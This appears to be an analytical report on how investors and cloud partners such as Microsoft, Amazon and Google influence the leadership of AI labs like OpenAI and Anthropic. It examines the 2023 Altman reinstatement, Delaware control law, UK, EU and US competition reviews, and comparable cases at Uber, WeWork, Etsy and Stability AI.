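
On the Sunday after Altman's removal, Kahn (2023) predicted in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* that if Altman returned, it would probably be because of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. In 2026, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff claimed that Microsoft had been "instrumental" in Altman's reinstatement and in choosing the new board. Nadella denied demanding that OpenAI reinstate Altman. He testified that Microsoft wanted to stabilise OpenAI, asked the board for clarity, and prepared to hire Altman and his colleagues if necessary.

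Microsoft's job offer affected the dispute even if Nadella never demanded anything, because staff who threaten to resign are more convincing if they have somewhere to go. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to hire OpenAI's team and match their pay and unvested shares. Divided equally among 750 people, that would be about $33 million each, although some staff must have had much more at stake than others.

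The offer was also believable. In the earlier worked example, a partner's threat to leave worked only if the partner would be better off leaving. By Saturday, there was a chance that OpenAI's staff would leave whatever Microsoft did. Nadella said that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing," but that the worst outcome would be for them to join a competitor. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He may therefore have seen the offer as a precaution, as he testified, but it would still have pressured the directors because it made a mass departure easier.

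Microsoft's licence strengthened its position because, together with its own data centres and OpenAI's researchers, Microsoft could have used it to continue much of OpenAI's work without OpenAI's board. Musk's lawyer confronted Nadella with an interview in which he had said of OpenAI that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them." Nadella said that he had been talking about technology, and that Microsoft would still have had what it needed if OpenAI had imploded.

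Microsoft also controlled the computers OpenAI ran on. The messages from those days that GeekWire and Field reported contain no threat to switch them off. Microsoft may not have needed to make one, since the directors knew that OpenAI depended on a single cloud supplier. But cutting OpenAI off would have hurt Microsoft too. Nadella testified that the company had taken a "massive dependency on OpenAI" and had diverted scarce computing capacity from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board had projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment.

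Altman's text about D'Angelo's proposal is harder to reconcile with Nadella's account. If the text is accurate, Nadella helped reject a settlement that the directors might have accepted. But Altman was writing to an ally during a negotiation and may have exaggerated Nadella's support. Even if he didn't, Nadella could have rejected one proposed board without insisting that Altman return.

### The tender offer and the other investors

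When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's staff were waiting to sell shares in a tender offer led by Thrive Capital, a New York investment firm. Press reports at the time put OpenAI's valuation at about $86 billion and suggested that the purchase might not go ahead without Altman. It went ahead after he returned.

For an employee who expected to sell $2 million of shares, Altman's return was the safest outcome financially. Joining Microsoft would also have protected her if the company matched her shares as planned. She stood to lose most by staying at an OpenAI run by someone else, because the sale might collapse and many of her colleagues might leave. Thrive and Microsoft therefore reduced the financial risk to staff of opposing the board, whether or not either company intended this.

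People may have signed the letter for reasons other than money. Some were loyal to Altman, and others may have believed the directors were destroying the company for no good reason. Sutskever, who had a very large holding, testified that he had not been worried about losing it.

Press reports also said other investors were pressing for Altman's return and considering suing the directors. Such a suit would have been hard to win because the directors ran a charity whose mission came before investors' returns, and no investor appears to have sued over the dismissal. A threat to sue can still frighten a director who might have to pay for her own defence. The evidence of pressure from these investors comes from news reports, whereas the evidence about Microsoft includes messages and sworn testimony.

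### Choosing the new directors

Court filings originally blacked out the names of the people Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed on the Tuesday. An unredacted version came out during Nadella's testimony, and GeekWire published many of the names.

| Candidate | Microsoft's response | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diane Greene, former head of Google's cloud business | Nadella objected; Scott gave her a "strong, strong no" | Did not join |
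| Bing Gordon, former Amazon director | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected | Did not join |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, former head of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her | Joined in March 2024 |
| Larry Summers, former US Treasury secretary | Smith called him "too risky" | Joined in November 2023 |

Nadella acknowledged that he objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Microsoft, a commercial partner, was therefore judging candidates for a charity's board partly by its own business interests. Nadella also testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's opinions.

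That is true of the board's legal powers. But Altman was negotiating his own return, and Microsoft's job offer was his alternative if the talks failed. He had little reason to propose someone Microsoft opposed. When he settled on Summers, he asked Microsoft's executives, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked to call Summers that night.

GeekWire describes this influence as a "shadow veto," which fits the results better than the idea that Microsoft picked the board. Nadella, Scott and Smith put forward at least ten people whom none of the others rejected, but only one of them, Desmond-Hellmann, was on OpenAI's board in May 2026. Greene and Gordon never joined, though there is no way to know whether they would have if Nadella had not objected. Summers joined despite Smith's doubts.

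Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested for the board had a background in safety. Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed directors mature enough to ensure it "doesn't blow up." Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher, joined the board nine months later. Microsoft could affect the board's expertise without asking for less safety work, because Altman was asking its executives for advice and they were looking for other qualities in directors.

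Nadella had also wanted to avoid another surprise. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) reported on the Monday after the firing that Nadella was calling for changes to OpenAI's governance but had not made clear whether Microsoft would seek a director of its own. At the end of November, OpenAI gave Microsoft a board observer seat, which made Microsoft more likely to hear about another plan to dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

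### Investors, staff or the board's own mistakes

The directors held out for longer than one would expect if Microsoft's power had decided the outcome. Nadella had a plan by Saturday evening to hire Altman, but the directors still appointed Shear on Sunday night. Altman also returned on worse terms than he might have expected with a trillion-dollar company behind him. He lost his board seat and had to accept an investigation, while D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, stayed on the board.

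The staff letter fits the timing better, since the directors gave in after most of the company had threatened to leave. Piedmont Exedra reported that Sutskever said he changed sides to keep OpenAI from being destroyed and called the decision a "Hail Mary." But he had signed the letter by Monday morning, and the other three directors still had a majority without him.

Staff resignations explain those three directors' decisions less well. Murati told Altman on Sunday night that the board members "don't care if everyone quits." Sutskever recalled that when executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. Directors who believed that might have accepted the resignations.

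Microsoft's offer meant that OpenAI's researchers could resign and continue their work together under Altman, in a company with no charitable mission and no nonprofit board to supervise them. If they had scattered instead, their work might at least have slowed down. Even a director willing to see OpenAI collapse would therefore have had less reason to let it happen. This is an inference from the directors' position and may not be what persuaded them.

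The directors also made mistakes that turned people against them. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Nadella called their conduct "amateur city" and said he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement about candour, although the directors had 52 pages of accusations. Microsoft was left to explain the dismissal as a quarrel within OpenAI. By Sunday morning, Scott was telling colleagues that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss," according to an email published by Internal Tech Emails (2026).

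Poor preparation explains why so few people defended the decision, but not how people with no vote on the board could reverse it. An equally clumsy dismissal might have stood at a company whose staff could not leave together, or whose main partner could not hire them.

The staff's threat to leave was probably the most important pressure on the board, and Microsoft's offer made it much stronger. A better explanation from the directors might have weakened the threat, particularly if Murati had supported them. Toner testified that Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind," meaning staff would have followed her lead. Murati had told the directors that she would not stay on as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" their decision. Murati and the directors were each waiting for the other to justify the dismissal to staff, and neither did.

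## How courts and competition authorities judge a minority holder's influence

Courts and competition authorities measure influence because some legal rules apply only above a certain level of it. In Delaware, a shareholder with enough influence over a company owes duties to the other shareholders. UK and EU authorities can review a link between two firms as a merger if one has enough influence over the other. In December 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry into whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. A backer can fall below all these levels and still affect who runs a lab.

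| Test | What the holder must have | Can a holder with few votes meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware: controlling stockholder | Most of the votes; or the right to choose most directors; or at least a third of the votes, with power equivalent to a majority holder's and authority over management | Only with a right to choose most directors |
| UK: material influence | The ability to affect the company's policy materially | Yes, even through a supply contract |
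| UK: de facto control | The ability to determine the company's policy | Yes, in principle |
| EU: decisive influence | The ability to determine or block strategic decisions, such as the budget or senior appointments | Yes, usually through vetoes |

### When a Delaware shareholder is in control

Delaware law lets a company's shareholders vote and bargain selfishly unless they control the company. If a controlling stockholder does a deal with the company, a court can require proof that both the price and the negotiation were fair. Delaware courts have long applied this rule to some shareholders with less than half the votes. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), the French company Alcatel owned 43.3% of Lynch Communication Systems. One of its representatives opposed new contracts for Lynch's managers and told the other directors, "We are 43 percent owner. You have to do what we tell you." The directors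 gave way, and the Delaware Supreme Court treated Alcatel as the controller.

Elon Musk owned about 22% of Tesla in 2018, when its board granted him a pay package initially valued at around $56 billion. In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, held that he was nevertheless a controlling stockholder and had failed to prove the package fair, according to the law firm Morris James (2026). The court found that he had controlled this one transaction, as Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's Tesla Compensation* explains. His influence came partly from the directors' belief that they could not replace him as chief executive, and partly from his personal ties to them.

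The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's Tesla pay award in December 2025 without deciding whether he had controlled the company. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, the justices had "varying views on liability" and ruled on the narrower ground that cancelling the award was the wrong remedy.

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature amended section 144 of the state's company law so that a shareholder with less than a third of the votes is not a controlling stockholder unless it can choose most of the directors. The amendment also lets controllers protect many deals from challenge by getting the approval of informed, disinterested directors or shareholders, as Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to do. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor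 Amendments* (2026) reports that many people saw the law as an attempt to keep companies that were thinking of leaving the state. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendment in February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*.

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon would be a controlling stockholder on these facts, because Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI is below the one-third threshold and Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Microsoft and SoftBank together would hold about 40% of OpenAI, but they would have control only if they had agreed to act together and also had authority over OpenAI's management.

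The OpenAI Foundation can choose OpenAI's directors, so it seems to meet the test. OpenAI's other shareholders could therefore challenge a deal that favoured the Foundation more easily than one that favoured Microsoft, although the Foundation exists to protect OpenAI's mission. At Anthropic, either the founders' company or the Long-Term Benefit Trust might meet the test, depending on how a court treated the division of rights over the board between them.

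The amendment also makes it harder to challenge an investor that gains power over a company by controlling its access to money. In a 2018 case about the software company Basho, the Court of Chancery found that the investment firm Georgetown had used its veto over new financing to block Basho's alternatives until Basho accepted Georgetown's terms. The court treated Georgetown as a controller and ordered it and others to pay about $20 million. An investor with less than a third of the votes could now do the same without becoming a controlling stockholder, though the company might still sue it on other grounds.

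### How British and European merger law define influence

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out the three levels of control in UK merger law. A firm with material influence can affect another company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. A firm with de facto control can determine that policy, and one with a controlling interest has outright voting control. "Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy. No clear line separates the first two levels, so the CMA looks at votes, board seats, loans and supply contracts together.

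The CMA can also find material influence when an investor has made no threat. In its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), one possible sign is that a company becomes less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects a conflict with the investor. Pfeffer and Salancik's theory of resource dependence predicts the same behaviour.

The EU test, decisive influence, requires more than material influence, but a veto over strategic decisions can be enough. The European Commission gives particular weight to vetoes over the budget and the appointment of senior managers. An investor with very few shares could therefore meet the test if a lab needed its consent to appoint a chief executive, but would be less likely to if the lab only asked for its opinion. In June 2024, the Commission said Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

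### What American investigators found in the contracts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to answer questions and hand over documents even when it isn't accusing them of anything. It used this power in January 2024 to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the contracts as they stood in September 2024:

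- At least one contract let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab. At least one also gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.
- Besides Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud services, at least one partnership effectively prevented the lab from releasing a model itself before the model reached its partner's cloud, or from keeping substantially better models for its own direct customers.
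- At least one cloud company could see how many customers the lab had and how its revenue changed from week to week. More than one had access to core technology, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output.
- Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. Google had publicly promised to invest about $2.55 billion, so Anthropic was due to pay Google more than it would receive.

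Consultation and advance notice give a partner time to object, but not the power to choose a chief executive. A partner that sees a lab's weekly revenue can also tell when the lab is running short of money and is least able to refuse a demand. The FTC's staff found that some partners had used their rights more than others, but the published report does not identify which partner had which right.

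The documents also help to show when a partner could leave without losing much. One cloud company noted that if its lab ran out of money, it could resell or use the computing equipment it had built for the lab. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive. Both facts reduce what a partner would lose by leaving, and in the earlier worked example, a partner's threat to leave was credible only if that loss was small.

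Leaving was harder for OpenAI, which agreed in July 2019 to move its software to Microsoft's cloud. Changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's announcement that such partnerships "can create lock-in," but her staff wrote that they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law or how the partnerships affected competition. Two of the five commissioners dissented in part, in the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

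### How the CMA judged Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. The CMA withheld many details from the published decision at the companies' request, but the decision describes how each company presented the relationship.

Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. The admission probably did Microsoft little harm, because the CMA has only four months to act after a deal becomes known and could no longer review what had happened in 2019. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024, it made a new submission about Microsoft's position over five critical inputs, and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI was renegotiating its contracts with Microsoft around that time, which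 gave it a reason to want a regulator to know about the pressure. The CMA also read both companies' internal documents, so it did not rely on OpenAI's account alone.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered three sources of Microsoft's power over OpenAI. As OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft had few formal rights but regular contact with OpenAI's managers, and it had used its position to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. As the main supplier of compute, it could put significant pressure on OpenAI. The third source was Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology and its rights over how OpenAI sold that technology. In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI also found other investors, released products that competed with Microsoft's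 and made a deal with Apple, so the CMA concluded that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy.

Between 2019 and 2023, Microsoft had a contractual right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit but never used it. It no longer had that right by November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman. A Microsoft director's vote would not have saved Altman, because the four directors who removed him would still have been a majority of seven. But the director might have learned of the plan beforehand.

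The CMA described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events of November 2023. The board had dismissed Altman for reasons unconnected with Microsoft, and Microsoft then had little direct contact with the directors. The CMA found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff also played important parts. Microsoft gave its views on the new board through Altman, and its role was "not decisive."

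This is consistent with the messages from the 2026 trial, in which Microsoft's executives objected to two candidates who never joined OpenAI's board. The CMA was asking whether Microsoft could determine OpenAI's policy, and a partner can rule out candidates without being able to choose the directors. The CMA also had broader evidence than the trial exhibits. But in its published decision, it redacted part of the passage on how Altman and Microsoft discussed the new directors, so outsiders cannot check whether it had seen the same messages.

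Microsoft's influence over OpenAI never received a full merger review. In 2019, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) saw no reason to investigate because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK. When Microsoft told the CMA about its $10 billion investment in 2023, the CMA decided that Microsoft's level of influence had not changed. By the time the CMA investigated, it could act only if that influence had increased to de facto control.

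The partnership also loosened during the inquiry. Microsoft gave up its board observer seat and, six weeks before the decision, much of its exclusive right to supply compute. The CMA relied partly on the change to compute supply. OpenAI had its own reasons to want more suppliers, so the inquiry may not have caused that change, but companies under investigation can improve their position by relaxing their contracts. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, warned that the decision was only about jurisdiction, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

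### How it judged Google, Amazon and Anthropic

Google held non-voting shares and convertible notes in Anthropic. A side letter, first signed in 2022, also gave it the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA learned of the letter only in April 2024, through its inquiry into Amazon.

In November 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no right to a board seat, and Anthropic could buy compute and sell its models elsewhere. To Anthropic's knowledge, none of the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust worked or had worked at Google. The CMA accepted that consultation rights could in principle give an investor influence, but noted that other Anthropic investors had the same or similar rights. Those rights therefore do less to distinguish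 Google from other investors, though a chief executive might still listen more closely to an investor that also supplies the company's chips.

In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that it could not review the deal because Anthropic's UK sales were below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any UK market was below 25%. The Independent's *Competition regulator clears Amazon's partnership with AI firm Anthropic* quotes the CMA as saying that it therefore "did not need to reach a conclusion on material influence," so the decision is not evidence that Amazon lacked influence.

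Amazon also had a right to hear about any potential change of control at Anthropic in time to make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*. Such a right can discourage other buyers, because a rival could spend months and millions of dollars preparing a bid only for Amazon to offer slightly more. Amazon could thus affect who might take over Anthropic, and who would lead it afterwards, without any vote.

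### Hiring the leaders without buying the company

A large technology company can also change a startup's leadership by hiring its leaders. FTC staff described three such deals from 2024, and in 2025 Meta made a much larger one with Scale AI, which prepares training data.

| Startup | Partner | Startup's chief executive | New job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflection | Microsoft | Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive of Microsoft AI |
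| Character.AI | Google | Noam Shazeer | Vice-president and one of three leaders of the Gemini models |
| Adept | Amazon | David Luan | Head of one of Amazon's AI units |
| Scale AI | Meta | Alexandr Wang | Chief AI officer |

Microsoft, Google and Amazon each hired some staff from a different startup and licensed its technology. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, and Google paid about $2.7 billion for its deal with Character.AI. Meta instead paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI.

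Delaware law gives shareholders a vote on a merger or on the sale of nearly all of a company's assets. A startup that grants a non-exclusive licence still owns its technology, so its board can normally approve the deal without that vote. The chief executive can then resign without anyone's approval, and California law makes it very hard to stop employees from joining a competitor. Shareholders who wanted to keep her therefore have no vote they can use to stop her leaving.

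Investors with a veto over large contracts may have little reason to use it. Suppose a startup's investors have put in $400 million, and a partner offers $600 million for a licence and offers jobs to the staff it wants. If the investors block the licence, those people can still leave, and the remaining company may be worth $50 million. The investors will probably accept, even if they would rather keep the team. Their consent is therefore weak evidence that they wanted new leaders.

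Microsoft's 2023 plan to hire Altman would have worked in a similar way, because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. The same plan would cost far more now that OpenAI's staff own shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the OpenAI Foundation's right to approve the sale of a material part of the company's assets would not obviously cover a non-exclusive licence, and the Foundation could not use that right to stop staff from resigning.

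Competition authorities can treat deals between AI labs and their investors or commercial partners as mergers. In September 2024, the UK's CMA decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger because the team and its know-how were the core of Inflection's business. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had not been a strong competitor. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger but lacked jurisdiction after a court ruling limited its power to review small transactions.

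### Whom directors must serve when investors disagree

Directors who approve a licence must also decide how to divide the money, and investors may disagree about the split. *In re Trados* (2013) concerned a software company whose board, which included several venture capitalists, sold it for $60 million. The preferred shareholders, mostly venture capital funds, had a contractual right to the first $57.9 million. The board had also promised managers $7.8 million if they completed a sale. The preferred shareholders accepted $52.2 million, and the ordinary shareholders received nothing.

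The Court of Chancery held that directors must honour the preferred shareholders' contracts but, where they have a choice, should serve the ordinary shareholders' long-term interests. A director from a venture capital fund cannot favour a quick sale just because the fund wants its cash back. The directors in this case still won, because the court found that the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale.

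This rule can encourage risk. Suppose the company could have turned down the sale and gambled on a product with an equal chance of making it worth $200 million or nothing. If the preferred shareholders could claim only their $57.9 million, they would expect about $29 million from the gamble, half of what they were owed. The ordinary shareholders would expect about $71 million, compared with at most $2.1 million from a sale, so directors who followed *Trados* would have a reason to gamble. In a public benefit corporation, the directors' duty to balance other interests might restrain them.

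### What a company can promise one shareholder

Investors can get power over leadership more directly by contract. When the investment bank Moelis & Company listed in 2014, it agreed to ask its founder, Ken Moelis, for approval before taking any of 18 kinds of action, including appointing or removing senior officers. In February 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that most of this agreement was invalid because state law gives the board the job of managing the company.

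The legislature reversed that rule within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company promise a current or future shareholder not to take certain actions without that shareholder's approval. The company must receive something in return, and the contract cannot contradict its charter. A lab could therefore agree, in exchange for compute, not to replace its chief executive without its cloud partner's consent.

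Directors who signed such a contract would still owe their usual duties, and a shareholder could sue them for agreeing to it. At OpenAI, the contract also could not override the powers the charter gives the Foundation. But a court might enforce it in a company without those protections, and the public might not learn of it if the company were private. None of the published contracts at OpenAI or Anthropic gives a commercial partner this right.

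### Who can enforce a public benefit purpose

Only shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purpose against profit. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At OpenAI's June 2026 valuation, 2% was worth about $17 billion, so very few holders other than the Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank could sue alone. Listing made suing much easier at Anthropic, where about 24,100 shares were enough at the offer price of $83.

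People whom a dangerous model might hurt have no such right to sue unless they own enough shares. Shareholders who do qualify may care more about profit, and could instead accuse the directors of giving the mission too much weight. A claim that the directors gave the mission too much or too little weight would be hard to win, because the law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it.

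OpenAI has an additional safeguard in the attorneys general who supervise its Foundation. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent for them to supervise.

### Influence that harms safety but not competition or shareholders

Suppose Microsoft persuaded OpenAI to release a model after one month of safety testing instead of four. A competition authority might see no harm in this, because customers would get a new product sooner and rivals could still compete. If OpenAI's shareholders all profited, none would have reason to complain that Microsoft had treated them unfairly. The extra risk would fall on the public, but neither the test for harm to competition nor the test for fairness to shareholders measures public safety.

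Merger law could make a lab less safe by making it more independent. A lab that is no longer influenced by a cautious partner may face more competition and hurry its releases. An authority might also block a merger that would have ended a race between two labs. It would have to judge the merger's effect on prices, choice and innovation, and might give little weight to the extra time the merger would allow for testing.

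Delaware law requires directors to pay some attention to safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of the ice-cream company Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. He claimed that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, which was essential to the business. A shareholder in a lab could make a similar claim if its directors had never set up a way to monitor the risks of its models. Such a claim would usually follow an accident, and it would compensate the company for its losses. It would target the directors. A cloud partner that was neither a director nor a controlling stockholder would owe no such duty to monitor risks, even if it had pressed the directors to hurry.

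## Leaders removed or restored under investor pressure at other companies

Investors can force out a chief executive even when no Delaware court would treat them as controlling the company. In the cases below, the investors ranged from a group with about 40% of the votes to a fund with 0.02% of the shares.

| Company | Who pressed, and their stake | Main lever | Time taken | Outcome | Mission or safety |
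| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, 2017 | Benchmark and four others; about 40% of votes together | Joint demand that he resign | Less than a day from the letter | Travis Kalanick resigned | Dispute was about misconduct and governance |
| WeWork, 2019 | SoftBank; a little under a third of shares | Money the company needed | Six weeks from the prospectus | Adam Neumann resigned | Little part in the dispute |
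| Etsy, 2017 | Black-and-white Capital; 2% | Public criticism of costs | Same day the fund went public | Board replaced Chad Dickerson | Social certification lapsed later that year |
| Danone, 2021 | Artisan, about 3%; Bluebell, far less | Letters to a divided board | Four months | Board removed Emmanuel Faber | Legal mission survived him |
| Stability AI, 2023–24 | Coatue; stake not public | Letter, while cash ran short | Five months | Emad Mostaque resigned | No sign that safety was at issue |
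| Nvidia, 2026 | Two funds; about 0.04% together | Open letter, falling shares and the US president | 11 days | Board restored Jensen Huang | National security and export controls |
| ExxonMobil, 2021 | Engine No. 1; 0.02% | Votes of large funds | Under six months | Three new directors; chief executive stayed | Fund wanted planning for climate change |
| Meta, 2022 | Altimeter; about 0.1% | Open letter as shares fell | About two weeks | Job cuts; Mark Zuckerberg stayed | Little part in the dispute |

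### Investors who acted together at Uber

By June 2017, Travis Kalanick, who co-founded the ride-hailing company Uber, was on leave. A former engineer had described sexual harassment that managers ignored, and Google's sister company Waymo was suing Uber over self-driving technology. On 20 June, two partners from the venture capital firm Benchmark brought Kalanick a letter in Chicago from Benchmark, First Round Capital, Lowercase Capital, Menlo Ventures and Fidelity, calling on him to resign immediately. He agreed within hours.

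The New York Times reported that the five firms demanding that Kalanick resign owned more than a quarter of Uber's shares and had about 40% of the votes, short of a majority. Kalanick also had the right to fill three board seats. The investors never held a vote. Mike Isaac, who broke the story, later wrote in his book *Super Pumped* that they planned to make their demand public if he refused. A public fight would have hurt Uber, which was losing money and still had to raise more, and lowered the value of Kalanick's own shares.

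Investors got Travis Kalanick to resign as Uber's chief executive in a day, but they took another seven months to reduce his influence. He kept his board seat, and in September 2017 he appointed two more directors without consulting the others. Benchmark had already sued him in Delaware to cancel his right to fill those seats. In its complaint, Benchmark said it held 13% of the shares and 20% of the votes. The dispute ended in January 2018, when SoftBank bought a large stake, Uber abolished its supervoting shares and Benchmark dropped the suit.

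The investors' letter asked for independent directors and an experienced finance chief. It was not about the safety of Uber's self-driving cars, one of which killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in March 2018. By then Dara Khosrowshahi had been chief executive for more than six months. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the safety driver's inattention and, among other causes, an "inadequate safety culture" in Uber's self-driving division. Investors had replaced the previous chief executive over his conduct, but the new leadership had not fixed the dangerous self-driving programme, which the investors had not complained about.

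### Founders with votes but no cash

Adam Neumann had more formal protection than Kalanick because his supervoting shares gave him a majority of votes at WeWork, an office-rental company, and the power to dismiss its directors. In August 2019 WeWork published a prospectus for a stock-market listing, and investors balked at its losses and at Neumann's private dealings with the company. SoftBank had valued WeWork at $47 billion in January, but by September bankers were discussing figures below $15 billion.

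Banks had promised WeWork $6 billion in loans, but only if the listing raised at least $3 billion, so without the listing the company would lose $9 billion in funding. SoftBank and several directors wanted Neumann out. He could have dismissed the directors, but that would not have brought in any money, and he had borrowed heavily against his own shares. He resigned as chief executive on 24 September.

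A month later, when WeWork was weeks from running out of cash, SoftBank offered $5 billion in loans, an early payment of $1.5 billion it already owed, and a tender offer of up to $3 billion for existing shares. Neumann gave up his board seat and his voting control. In return, he could sell up to $970 million of shares and would receive a $185 million consulting fee. SoftBank's offer resembled a deal in Aghion and Bolton's model, where an investor can pay a founder who has control to make a decision the founder dislikes.

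SoftBank expected to own about 80% of WeWork's shares but said it would not have a majority of the votes. One of its executives nevertheless became WeWork's executive chairman. Staff gained less from the rescue than they had hoped, because SoftBank withdrew the tender offer in April 2020, saying WeWork had not met the offer's conditions. After a lawsuit, SoftBank bought about half the shares it had offered to buy.

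Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, is the closest case at an AI developer. Bloomberg reported that the investment firm Coatue wrote to the company in October 2023 calling for Emad Mostaque, its founder and chief executive, to resign. Coatue blamed him for senior staff departures and the company's finances. Forbes reported that Stability expected to spend about $99 million on compute in 2023 and earn about $11 million in revenue.

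Mostaque resigned in March 2024, days after several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion had left. He wrote that his shares gave him full control of the board and that he was leaving to work on decentralised AI. If he did control the board, no investor could have voted him out. He may still have been under pressure to leave, because the company needed new money and its existing backers had lost confidence in him. The public evidence doesn't show how much that pressure and his interest in decentralised AI each contributed to his resignation.

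New investors arrived that June with a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju. According to The Information, suppliers forgave about $100 million of Stability's debts and released it from about $300 million of future commitments. No reports suggest that the suppliers had a say in choosing Akkaraju, but his rescue plan might have failed if they had insisted on payment. The investors' reported complaints were about management and money. Stability kept releasing models that anyone could download, so the change of leader did not immediately end its commitment to openness.

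Mark Zuckerberg has the kind of voting control that Neumann had, and it has protected his position at Meta. He owns roughly 13% of the shares but has about 61% of the votes. In 2019, about two-thirds of the votes cast by outside shareholders favoured replacing him as chair with an independent director, but the proposal failed easily.

Outside investors can still influence what Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. In October 2022, the investment firm Altimeter Capital published a letter urging the company to cut its staff by a fifth, reduce spending on data centres and limit its investment in virtual reality. Days later Meta reported weak results, and its shares lost about a quarter of their value in a day. On 9 November it announced 11,000 job cuts, about 13% of its staff. Zuckerberg did not accept the limit on virtual reality. He may have planned the job cuts before he read the letter, and nothing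 obliged him to make any cuts he had not already planned, because Meta was earning billions of dollars a year in profit and did not need Altimeter's money.

### Small holders at companies with a social purpose

On 2 May 2017, Black-and-white Capital published a letter criticising spending at Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods in which it owned a 2% stake. Etsy announced the same day that Josh Silverman, one of its directors, would replace Chad Dickerson as chief executive, and that it would cut 80 jobs. Etsy must have been working on these changes before the letter came out, so the letter cannot have caused them. The fund's earlier private complaints to the board might have, as might Etsy's slowing growth. By the end of June, Etsy had announced cuts to more than a fifth of its staff.

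Etsy was also a certified B Corp, meaning that the nonprofit B Lab had found that it met certain social and environmental standards. To stay certified, it had to become a public benefit corporation. Under Silverman, Etsy declined to convert, saying that the process was complicated and untested for a listed company, and let the certification lapse at the end of 2017. The lapse is weak evidence that the investor's campaign made Etsy less principled, because B Lab's deadline predated the campaign and Dickerson had not converted the company in the years when he could have. Etsy's shares rose more than tenfold over the next four years, so investors had little reason to regret the change in leadership.

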